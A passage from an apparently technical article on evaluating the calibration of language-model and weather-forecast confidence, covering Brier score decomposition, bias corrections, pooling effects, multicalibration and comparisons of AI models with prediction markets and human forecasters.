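The sum for S leaves out groups with a single answer. The three corrected terms still combine to give the same total. In the first section's record of 200 answers, 90 of the 120 marked 90% were right, as were 40 of the 80 marked 60%. This gives an S of 0.0022 and a T of 0.0011. With only two groups, the correction is modest, lowering REL from 0.0175 to 0.0153 and RES from 0.0150 to 0.0139.

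Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on simulated forecasts whose true terms were known, using 100 trials of 250 forecasts with six different probabilities. On average, the ordinary formulas overestimated REL and RES by about 0.003 each, while the corrected formulas underestimated them by 0.001 and 0.0003, respectively. But the estimates of REL had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across trials, against a true value of 0.034. The correction therefore removes most of the bias but doesn't make the estimates from a single small test much more precise.

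A corrected REL or RES can be negative, which is impossible for the true value. To avoid this, Siegert shifts the terms toward their corrected values only as far as the allowed range permits.

Siegert also analyzed ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. The correction cut REL from 0.0009 to 0.0004, with a standard error of about 0.0005, so even more than 3,000 forecasts were too few to tell them apart from perfectly reliable ones. The corrected RES was 0.054, with a standard error of 0.003, so the forecasts were clearly informative.

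Chance also makes recalibration look more useful than it is. Subtracting RES from UNC estimates the Brier score after recalibration, and Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* concludes that this estimate is too optimistic. This happens because the same answers are used to calculate the new probabilities and to test them. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the new probabilities on one set of questions and scoring them on another.

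The base rate causes a similar problem in the Brier skill score. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample if its reference is the base rate of the same sample. Taking the base rate from earlier answers solves this.

### Letting the data choose the bins

The choice of bins can also change the reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted statistically corrected rain forecasts for Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different diagrams. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts were also unstable, typically because many forecasts shared a value that fell on the border between two bins. Language models that often state 90% or 95% confidence would cause the same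 problem.

Their alternative, called CORP, has no settings to choose. The letters stand for consistency, optimality, reproducibility and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm performs isotonic regression, the recalibration with a never-falling curve that produced the Niamey figures in the previous section. An invented set of 100 answers shows how it works:

| Stated confidence | Right, out of 20 | Frequency | After pooling |
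|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 13 | 65% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 14 | 70% | 63.3% |
| 90% | 11 | 55% | 63.3% |
| 99% | 18 | 90% | 90% |

1. Sort the answers by stated confidence and calculate the frequency for each value.
2. Move up the list until a frequency is lower than the one before it. Here that happens at 90%, where the frequency drops from 70% to 55%.
3. Pool the two groups. Together, 25 of 40 answers are right, or 62.5%.
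4. Compare the pooled frequency with the group below. Because 62.5% is less than the 65% at that level, pool again, which gives 38 of 60, or 63.3%.
5. Continue until no frequency is lower than the one before it, and plot the results against the stated confidence.

The pooled groups appear as flat stretches in the diagram and serve as its bins. The three terms come from differences between Brier scores, as in Siegert's method, with the pooled frequencies as the recalibrated forecast. In the example, the reliability term is 0.026 and the resolution term is 0.017. Without pooling, they would be 0.029 and 0.019, because the formulas would count the dip at 90% as real information. Dimitriadis and colleagues call these two terms miscalibration and discrimination, and proved that neither can be negative.

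In simulations, CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than ordinary binning at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly flat, where using very few bins did slightly better. This exception matters for language models whose accuracy hardly changes with their confidence. Pooling doesn't remove all the effects of chance, so a reliable model will still tend to get a reliability term a little above zero.

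### How far from the diagonal is too far?

Even a reliable model's points rarely lie exactly on the diagonal, so a reader needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars to show this. A simulation treats the stated probabilities as correct, marks each answer right with the probability the model stated, and calculates how often the answers in each group are right. After many repetitions, each group's bar covers most of its simulated frequencies, such as the middle 90%.

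With 20 answers at a stated confidence of 80%, the bar runs from 65% to 95%, so the 70% in the table is no evidence of overconfidence. At 90%, the bar runs from 80% to 100%, and the observed 55% is far outside it. At 99%, the bar starts at 95%, so the observed 90% is also outside. A diagram with ten such bars may well have one point outside by chance, so a single point just outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration.

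CORP diagrams can have consistency bands around the diagonal or confidence bands around the estimated curve. A consistency band shows whether the record is compatible with perfect reliability. A confidence band gives a plausible range for the true frequency, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept answers marked 90%. Both assume that the answers are independent, or at least exchangeable.

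### Smoothed calibration error

Tiny changes in confidence can drastically change the expected calibration error (ECE). A model that states 50% for every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. If it instead states 50.1% for the right answers and 49.9% for the wrong ones, and each value forms its own group, the ECE jumps to 0.499, although no user would notice the difference.

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the groups with a weighted average. At each point t on the confidence scale, their method averages the errors y − p of all answers, giving the most weight to answers with confidence close to t. The weights follow a bell curve of width σ, reflected at 0% and 100% so that none falls outside the scale. The smoothed error is the total size of these averages:

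smECE(σ) = ∫ |mean of K(t, p)(y − p)| dt

K is the bell curve, and σ is its width. A wider curve lets more positive and negative errors cancel, so smECE(σ) never rises as σ grows. The error therefore equals the width at exactly one value of σ, and Błasiok and Nakkiran report the error there. In the example, it is about 0.02 instead of 0.499. They proved that this error can't be far from the smallest average change in the stated probabilities that would make them perfectly reliable.

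*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different metric, also called "smooth ECE", with a fixed width of 0.01. Smoothing ECE still doesn't make it measure resolution. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that two recalibration methods were hard to compare using the smoothed diagrams, because the diagrams don't show sharpness. If a model states only a few round numbers, grouping its answers by stated number is simpler than smoothing and loses no information.

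### Confidence bunched near 100%

Ghosh and colleagues found that 87% of replies had a stated confidence of 90 or higher. At that rate, a test with 200 answers has only about 25 below 90, so what a diagram shows for the lower part of the scale is mostly noise.

Ten equal bins would put the other 175 answers in one bin and hide any differences between them. Suppose a model gives 180 answers, 60 each at 90%, 95% and 100% confidence, and that 60%, 75% and 90% of them are right, respectively. RES is 0.015 if each stated value is its own group, but zero if all the answers share one bin, and an evaluator using that bin would wrongly conclude that the model's confidence carried no information. Grouping answers by stated value, or using CORP, avoids this error. Adding questions that the model finds hard may also put more answers in the lower groups, but it changes the base rate, which makes tests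 harder to compare.

### Missing answers and wrong grades

Leaving out refusals and unreadable replies distorts REL and RES as well as the Brier score. Suppose 100 of Model B's wrong answers at 60% had come without a readable number. The remaining 900 answers have a Brier score of 0.146 instead of 0.1675. REL falls from 0.0175 to 0.003, because 53% of the remaining answers at 60% are right. RES falls by half, to 0.030, because many of the wrong answers that Model B had marked with its lower confidence are gone.

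Evaluators should report coverage, the share of questions with both an answer and a confidence value. It helps to count refusals separately from unreadable confidence values, because answers with unreadable values can still be graded, and their accuracy shows whether the missing cases are unusual. *ConfidenceBench* fills in missing cases with a random letter at 25% confidence, which adds a group that is reliable by construction. This lowers REL for a model that often refuses, and may raise its RES, because the group's accuracy is far below the base rate. Calculating the terms with and without the filled-in cases shows how much they depend on the rule.

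Grading errors distort the terms even when coverage is complete. Suppose a grader rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, regardless of confidence. A group with true frequency q then appears to have the frequency

b + (1 − a − b)q

This brings the groups' measured accuracies closer together and multiplies RES by (1 − a − b)². If a grader rejected 5% of Model B's right answers and made no other errors, RES would fall from 0.060 to 0.054 and REL would rise from 0.0175 to 0.025. Grading errors are most misleading when stated confidence is near 100%. If the grader rejects 3% of right answers, a model that is right 99% of the time when it states 99% will appear right only 96% of the time.

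An audit of randomly chosen grades can estimate a and b, and solving the equation for q then gives a corrected frequency. The auditor has to check both answers marked right and answers marked wrong, and should do so at each level of confidence. If a grader is more lenient with answers that sound certain, its errors will inflate the model's measured resolution, and a single pair of error rates can't correct for that.

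### Repeated answers to one question

Evaluators often ask a model each question several times, but a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so the answers are not independent. If a model answers each of 200 questions ten times, and the grades of two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the 2,000 answers estimate overall accuracy only as precisely as about 310 independent answers would. The 310 comes from dividing 2,000 by 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, where 9 is the number of other answers to each question.

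Treating the answers as independent makes the consistency bars too narrow, so a reliable model can seem unreliable. It also makes Ferro and Fricker's correction too small. If all ten answers to each question are the same, chance adds as much to REL as it would with 200 independent answers, but the formula subtracts only about a tenth of that amount.

Meteorologists face this problem because the weather in one hour resembles the weather in the next. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, built consistency bars for wind forecasts that allow for this correlation. In simulations, these bars contained the results of reliable forecasts much more dependably than bars that assumed independence. Pinson and colleagues thought that assuming independence might be acceptable for yes-or-no events, since forecasts with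 the same probability may be far apart in time. This reasoning doesn't apply to repeated answers, because a model is likely to give similar confidence each time, which would put the answers in the same group.

The usual solution is to resample by question. A computer draws at random from the 200 questions 200 times, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten answers to each question it draws. It calculates the terms for this set, then repeats the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times. The range of the results shows how much the terms would vary with a different set of questions. If several questions concern the same passage, the computer should draw passages instead. Resampling measures the spread of the estimates but doesn't remove their bias. A simpler choice for a reliability diagram is to plot one randomly chosen answer per question.

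### What a report should state

A reader can judge a published calibration result only if it includes at least:

- the event, the number of questions, the number of answers to each, and the base rate
- the coverage, and the rule for refusals and unreadable replies
- the grading method, and the error rates that an audit found in each direction
- the number of answers and the number right at each confidence value or in each bin
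- the Brier score and its three terms, with the grouping, any bias correction, and the treatment of the within-bin terms
- an interval for each term, from resampling by question

If space is short, the counts at each confidence value are the most useful item to report. From them, a reader can calculate ECE, AUROC and the three terms, apply Ferro and Fricker's correction, and draw the diagram.

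## Comparing models whose tests differ in difficulty

A full set of counts is enough to judge one model on one test. Comparing two models, or one model on two tests, is harder because the Brier score and its parts also depend on the questions. Meteorologists faced this problem when they pooled forecasts from places with different climates.

### Two islands

The meteorologist Thomas Hamill published a curve that indicated far more skill in five-day wind forecasts than experience suggested. Josip Juras had noticed a similar oddity in other published results. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) uses an imaginary planet to explain both findings.

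Hamill and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond knowing each island's climate. Daily temperatures have a mean of α on the first island and −α on the second, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The event being forecast is a temperature above zero. They simulated 40,000 days and drew the forecasts at random from the local climate, independently of each day's weather. As they increased α, moving the two climates apart, the pooled Brier skill score and the pooled AUROC both rose, even though the forecasts still gave the islanders no information beyond their local climate.

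For example, when α is 1, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. A forecaster who gives each island's own percentage as the forecast every day has a Brier score of 0.133 on each island. That equals each island's UNC, so the skill score is zero on both. When the islands are pooled, the base rate is 50% and UNC is 0.25, so the same forecasts have a skill score of 0.47. The AUROC also rises, from 0.5 on each island to 0.84 in the pool.

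Pooled scores give a forecaster credit just for knowing each island's climate. Hamill and Juras therefore recommend scoring each climate separately and, if a single number is needed, averaging the results, weighted by the number of forecasts. Another solution is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the island's own median.

The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 mm of precipitation in a day, using Gilbert's measure from the Finley dispute, now called the equitable threat score. The pooled score was about 0.415, higher than the scores at most individual locations. When they sorted the locations into six climate categories and averaged the six scores, they got about 0.28.

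### Easy and hard questions in one pool

Question sets can replace the islands in this example. Suppose Model C gets 95% of 500 arithmetic questions right and 45% of 500 trivia questions right. It states 95% confidence for every arithmetic answer and 45% for every trivia answer. Within each set, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so RES is zero and AUROC is 0.5.

Pooling the sets gives a RES of 0.0625 and an AUROC of 0.80, slightly better than Model B's 0.060 and 0.79 in the earlier example. A benchmark that combines easy and hard subjects can therefore make a model look good at spotting its own errors when it has only recognized the subject of each question.

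Whether this deserves credit depends on what the user already knows. Model C's figures would help someone who receives a stream of unlabeled answers, but not someone who can see that a question is about trivia and knows the model's record on trivia. This is Siegert's point that the reference should be the forecast one would otherwise use.

The variance of the outcomes shows where the extra skill comes from. UNC in the pool is 0.21. Of this, 0.0625 comes from the difference in accuracy between the two sets, and the other 0.1475 is the average UNC within them. Hamill and Juras offer two versions of the Brier skill score that remove the first part. In both, g stands for a set of questions, n_g for its size and ȳ_g for the base rate in it:

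Version 1: 1 − BS / Σ (n_g/N) ȳ_g(1 − ȳ_g)

Version 2: Σ (n_g/N) [1 − BS_g / (ȳ_g(1 − ȳ_g))]

Model C scores zero on both versions. The versions differ when some sets are much more uncertain than others, which Hamill and Juras showed with a second pair of islands. Suppose a model gets 99% of the easy half of the questions right but has no skill at picking out its errors, for a skill score of 0. On the hard half, it gets 50% right and has a skill score of 0.4. Version 2 averages the two scores and gives 0.20. Version 1 gives 0.38 because almost all of the uncertainty is in the hard half.

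Version 2 counts each subject equally, which is intuitive, but it can be very noisy. A model with 99% accuracy makes about two errors on a set of 200 questions, and its skill score for that set depends on how confident it was in those two answers. Version 1 is steadier and gives more weight to the subjects where most errors occur, which suits a user who mainly wants to catch errors.

Both versions need a base rate for each set, and taking it from earlier answers matters most when sets are small. Hamill and Juras suggest testing any scoring procedure before use by scoring the base-rate forecasts and confirming that they show no skill.

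### Accuracy and the Brier score

Two language models can also differ in UNC when they take the same test, because each model forecasts whether its own answers are right. Weather forecasters don't face this difficulty.

Ranking models by Brier score partly ranks them by accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0099, even though it has no resolution. Model B's confidence is far more useful for finding errors, but its score is 0.150 after perfect recalibration, about fifteen times as high.

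*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, ranks models in this way and treats the Brier score as its main measure of calibration. Its questions, which are kept private, fall into four categories of 50:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone drops it into a mug with a hole and turns the mug over
- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- recall of specific words from well-known books
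- "unknowable" facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each model answered every question three times. A human volunteer with internet access also answered them all, with one minute for each.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, however, so it would have scored about 0.143 just by stating 82.7% for every answer. Claude was right 76.0% of the time and would have scored 0.182. The same calculation is possible for every row of the published results. In this table, the last column is the Brier skill score, with the model's own accuracy as the reference:

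| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of a constant | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
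| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
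| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview falls from joint first among the models to seventh. The human volunteer, third by Brier score, comes out on top.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge, on the grounds that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores are weak evidence for this, since the two models tie to three decimal places. The expected calibration error supports it better, at 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On this measure GPT-5 Standard, at 0.067, did as well as Claude.

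They also report that larger models within a generation score better. After allowing for accuracy, this still holds for Anthropic's models, since each Opus model in the table has a higher skill score than the Sonnet model of its generation. It doesn't hold for OpenAI's models, where GPT-5 Mini and Nano have worse Brier scores than GPT-5 Standard but about the same skill scores.

Refusals make the OpenAI figures less certain. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, mostly on questions about the wording of copyrighted books. If the published averages include the random guesses that the benchmark fills in for such cases, Nano's skill score on the questions it answered is only about 0.22.

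The benchmark also compares models with a fixed baseline of 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence. Five models scored worse than this. One was Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 0.191. Its confidence was still informative, because always stating its overall accuracy of about 67% would have scored 0.220. The random guesser gets a lower score because events with a 25% base rate are less uncertain than events with a 67% base rate. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored clearly worse than it would have by always stating its own accuracy.

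The island effect can still inflate the skill scores, because some of the four categories are much harder than others. The volunteer got 88% of the mathematics questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. If the volunteer had given each category's accuracy as the confidence for every question in it, the Brier score would have been about 0.157. Measured against that reference, the volunteer's skill score falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so much of the apparent skill may have come from knowing which categories were hard. The calculation is approximate, because the four reported accuracies average 66%, not the 70.5% reported overall.

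The published error margins cover only the variation between repeated runs, which for Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 0.006. A different set of 200 questions would change the scores more. If a model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the standard error from the choice of questions is 0.014. The models in the middle of the table could easily rank in a different order.

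Accuracy still matters alongside the skill score. A user who wants correct answers may reasonably prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which makes about a quarter fewer mistakes than Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy and skill score measure different things, and the Brier score combines them, so it doesn't show which one a model is good at.

### Errors that cancel in the pool

Pooling inflates resolution, but it can also hide poor reliability. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for 100 medical answers, of which 65 are right, and for 100 legal answers, of which 95 are right. Pooled, 160 of the 200 answers are right, which matches the stated 80%, so REL is zero. Within each subject, however, REL is 0.0225, because the stated confidence is 15 points too high for the medical answers and 15 points too low for the legal ones. A doctor who trusts the 80% will overestimate how often the medical answers are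 right.

A test that mixes easy and hard questions is likely to produce errors of opposite sign, because people, and often models, are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, the pattern partly depends on the type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word questions but slightly underconfident on unknowable ones. Many models stated 25% confidence on unknowable questions but guessed right much more often than that.

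Such errors cancel more in some measures than in others. In the benchmark's "calibration gap", which is the average confidence minus the accuracy, any overconfident answer can offset any underconfident one. In REL, answers can offset each other only if they have the same stated confidence or are in the same bin.

One remedy is to check reliability separately in each group. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out that this works only if the groups don't overlap. A medical question in Spanish belongs to both the medical group and the Spanish group, so correcting each group separately could give it two different probabilities.

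Multicalibration is a stricter form of reliability that allows for overlap. A forecaster is multicalibrated for a list of groups if, in every group on the list and at every stated confidence, the frequency of right answers matches the confidence:

share right among answers in group g with confidence p = p, for every g and p

In practice, confidence only has to be close to accuracy, and larger gaps are allowed in very small groups. A developer can achieve this by finding a group and confidence level with a large gap, shifting those forecasts to close it, and repeating. On the data used for these adjustments, each shift lowers the Brier score by the gap squared times the share of answers affected. The score can't fall below zero, so the process ends.

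In the example, confidence in the medical answers would fall from 80% to 65%, and confidence in the legal ones would rise to 95%. RES would increase by 0.0225. Ordinary recalibration could not achieve this because it uses only the stated confidence, whereas this correction also uses the subject of the question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to language models.

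Multicalibration ensures calibration only for the specified groups. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of medical questions in English, medical questions in Spanish, legal questions in English and legal questions in Spanish, and states 80% confidence on all of them. It is right on 90% of the medical questions in English and 90% of the legal questions in Spanish, but only 70% of each of the other two kinds. Its accuracy is then 80% on medical questions, legal questions, English questions and Spanish questions, so it is multicalibrated for those four groups. But its confidence is 10 points too high or too low for each combination of subject and language.

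The variation that remains among answers with the same confidence is called grouping loss:

GL = (1/N) Σ (Qᵢ − qₖ)²

Here Qᵢ is the true probability that answer i is right, and qₖ is the frequency of right answers in its confidence group. In the four-way example, GL is 0.10², or 0.01. The Brier score then splits as

Brier score = REL + GL + average of Qᵢ(1 − Qᵢ)

The last two terms add up to UNC − RES, which is 0.150 for Model B. The formula splits this total into a part that better information could remove and a part that cannot be removed.

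No one can observe Qᵢ, but any useful way of splitting a confidence group gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. In an earlier example, using repeated sampling to split Model B's less confident answers raised RES by 0.016, so Model B's grouping loss was at least 0.016. Such estimates need separate test data, because chance inflates them as it does RES.

The "true probability" also depends on what counts as known. Anyone with the answer key could set every Qᵢ to 0 or 1, and the grouping loss would then be the whole 0.150. The grouping loss is meaningful only relative to information that the model or its user could have, such as the subject, the language or the agreement between repeated answers.

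Multicalibration gives a guarantee for groups that someone has specified, and identifies the direction of each error. Grouping loss measures how much accuracy varies among answers given the same confidence, including differences between groups that no one has specified, but it doesn't locate those differences.

### Forecasting the same events

If several models forecast the same events in the outside world, such as elections and prices, the base rate is the same for all of them. UNC is therefore identical too, and any difference in Brier score must come from REL or RES. Prediction markets supply many such events. On Polymarket, for instance, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability.

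*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The models saw only the question and could not look anything up. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.210, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.234, which is worse than the base rate.

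Li and colleagues use one base rate for nine domains, from weather to politics. If "yes" outcomes are rarer in some domains than in others, a model could get part of its lead of 0.024 to 0.033 just by stating lower probabilities in those domains, like the forecaster on the two islands. Differing base rates also make scores hard to compare between domains. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.208 on sports, but if only 15% of the weather events happened, always stating 15% would have scored 0.1275 on weather.

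Their Murphy decomposition, for a model that they label only "Opus", shows how UNC can mislead even within one study:

| Questions resolved | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| After June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The Brier score is better on the later questions, whose outcomes the model was less likely to have seen in training. The whole improvement comes from the uncertainty term (UNC), which is lower because the later outcomes were less evenly split between "yes" and "no". The skill score fell from 0.11 to 0.10. Reliability improved and resolution got worse, as one would expect if the model gives less extreme probabilities when it hasn't seen the outcome in training.

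### Paired differences

When two forecasters face the same events, the most precise comparison works question by question. For forecasters A and B, with probabilities a and b and outcome y, the paired Brier difference is the average of

(a − y)² − (b − y)²

A negative difference favors A. Events that no one expected raise the squared errors of both A and B, and these increases largely cancel in the difference. If the squared errors of A and B have the same variance and a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is √(1 − r) times what it would be if A and B answered separate sets of questions.

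Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 between the Claude models on the later questions. Pairing therefore halves the standard error, as quadrupling the number of questions would. The Brier scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were 0.183 and 0.192, and their 95% intervals mostly overlapped. But the paired difference was 0.009 in favor of Opus 4.1, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017.

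That interval only just excludes zero, and it was one of five comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the newer model forecasts worse. The interval does make a large improvement unlikely. Sonnet 4.6 was no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though 480 of the questions resolved between the two models' training cutoffs, so only the newer model could have been trained on their outcomes. The only clear gain, 0.024, was from the smaller to the larger Qwen model.

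Pairing can use only the questions that both models answered. Sonnet 4.6 returned a readable probability for 1,152 of the later questions, and Sonnet 4.5 did so for 1,502. If the missing questions were unusually hard or easy, the comparison doesn't extend to them.

A market price can take the place of the second model. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define an "Alpha Score" as the market's Brier score minus the model's on the same questions. Because UNC cancels, the score has two parts:

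Alpha = (RES of model − RES of market) + (REL of market − REL of model)

A model beats the market by better separating events that happen from those that don't, by stating more reliable probabilities, or both. The paper's leaderboard comes from a simulation with placeholder names, so it is not evidence about real models, but the mathematics shows how many questions such a contest needs.

Let b be the market's probability for one event, p the model's, and q the true one. The difference in squared error is

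(b − y)² − (p − y)² = b² − p² − 2y(b − p)

Only y is random, and its variance is q(1 − q), so the variance of the difference is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². For a model that copies the market, both this variance and Alpha are zero. A model that departs further from the price can gain more, but its score is also noisier.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage with a one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming events near 50% and a typical departure of 15 points. Detecting an advantage of 0.05 takes 56 forecasts. The number quadruples each time the advantage halves, from 348 at 0.02 to 1,392 at 0.01 and 5,567 at 0.005.

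They had fewer in their first real experiment. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 Polymarket questions in five arrangements. The model could use tools to look up market data but could not search the web. UNC was 0.249 for every arrangement:

| Arrangement | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
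| Pipeline: a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
| Ensemble: three agents forecast independently | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Orchestrator: one agent combines the views of three specialists | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Debate: three agents criticize one another's forecasts | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Consensus: three agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

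No arrangement beat the market price a day before the outcome, which scored 0.152. The debate has the same REL as the ensemble but lower resolution and a worse score. The two arrangements in which agents respond to one another have the lowest resolution of the five, which fits the researchers' prediction that pressure to agree would suppress useful differences.

The evidence for this is weak. With ten bins and 100 forecasts, even a perfectly reliable forecaster whose probabilities were spread evenly over the scale would have an expected REL of about 0.017, so the values in the table, from 0.013 to 0.026, are compatible with no miscalibration. Paired tests on the 94 questions that every arrangement completed gave p-values of 0.075 to 0.082 for consensus against the three best arrangements, and no difference was significant after correction for ten comparisons. Resampling the questions gave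 95% intervals that excluded zero for those three pairs, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat this result as exploratory.

These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.192 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored in Li and colleagues' test, because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's questions had a higher UNC and their model had market data. They chose markets with prices spread over the whole scale, because most prices in an unfiltered sample are extreme and the arrangements would have agreed to within one or two points. The model's skill score ranged from 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.11 for the same model answering from memory.

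### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a paired comparison between AI systems and people. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus chose the ten bots from a field of 173 by their results on other questions. If it had chosen the bots that did best on these 99, part of their lead would have been due to luck.

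Metaculus uses its own head-to-head score rather than the Brier score, and zero means equal performance. The bots averaged −1.25 points per question (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 (interval −28.63 to −11.41). The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Counting wins would therefore have shown a much clearer human lead than the average score did.

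*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap in the summer, with the bot team averaging −0.26 (p = 0.935). The change since spring could also easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark, which compares models with a group of people who have outstanding forecasting records.

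A result that is not significant doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The spring interval includes both a human lead of almost five points and a bot lead of more than two. Even with professionals as the baseline, the gap can narrow from one season to the next because the questions became easier, since any two competent teams will state similar probabilities and get similar scores on questions with nearly certain outcomes. Publishing each team's REL and RES, with the UNC of each season's yes-or-no questions, would help show whether that had happened.

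## Confidence that models state in words

Most of the forecasts in the last section were numbers that models wrote when asked. This kind of confidence is the easiest to collect and the kind that users see. But the number depends on how the evaluator asks for it, and recent experiments cast doubt on whether it measures the chance that the model's answer is right.

### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence number together, as *ConfidenceBench* does. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) used this format with 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked models for some written reasoning and then a probability for every option. The option with the highest probability counted as the answer. If the probabilities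 did not add up to 1, the researchers divided each by the total.

Other researchers ask for the model's confidence after it has answered. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "no chance" to "almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. Researchers can also ask before the model answers, for example whether it would be able to solve a problem.

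Instead of asking for a number, an evaluator can also let the model choose between answering and passing. A pass shows only that the model's confidence fell below some unknown level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) classes both passing and hedging as behavioral signals. It argues that behavior, stated confidence and token confidence are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

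A model's stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones much better when the model reasons before answering. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 questions. When it had to answer at once, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning first, the AUROC rose to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Better answers don't explain the whole gain, because on factual questions about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no stored estimate of its confidence, and that the number it states summarizes the alternatives that came up during the reasoning. A second model that saw only the reasoning could reconstruct much the same confidence. The experiment covers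 only DeepSeek R1-32B, so other models may differ.

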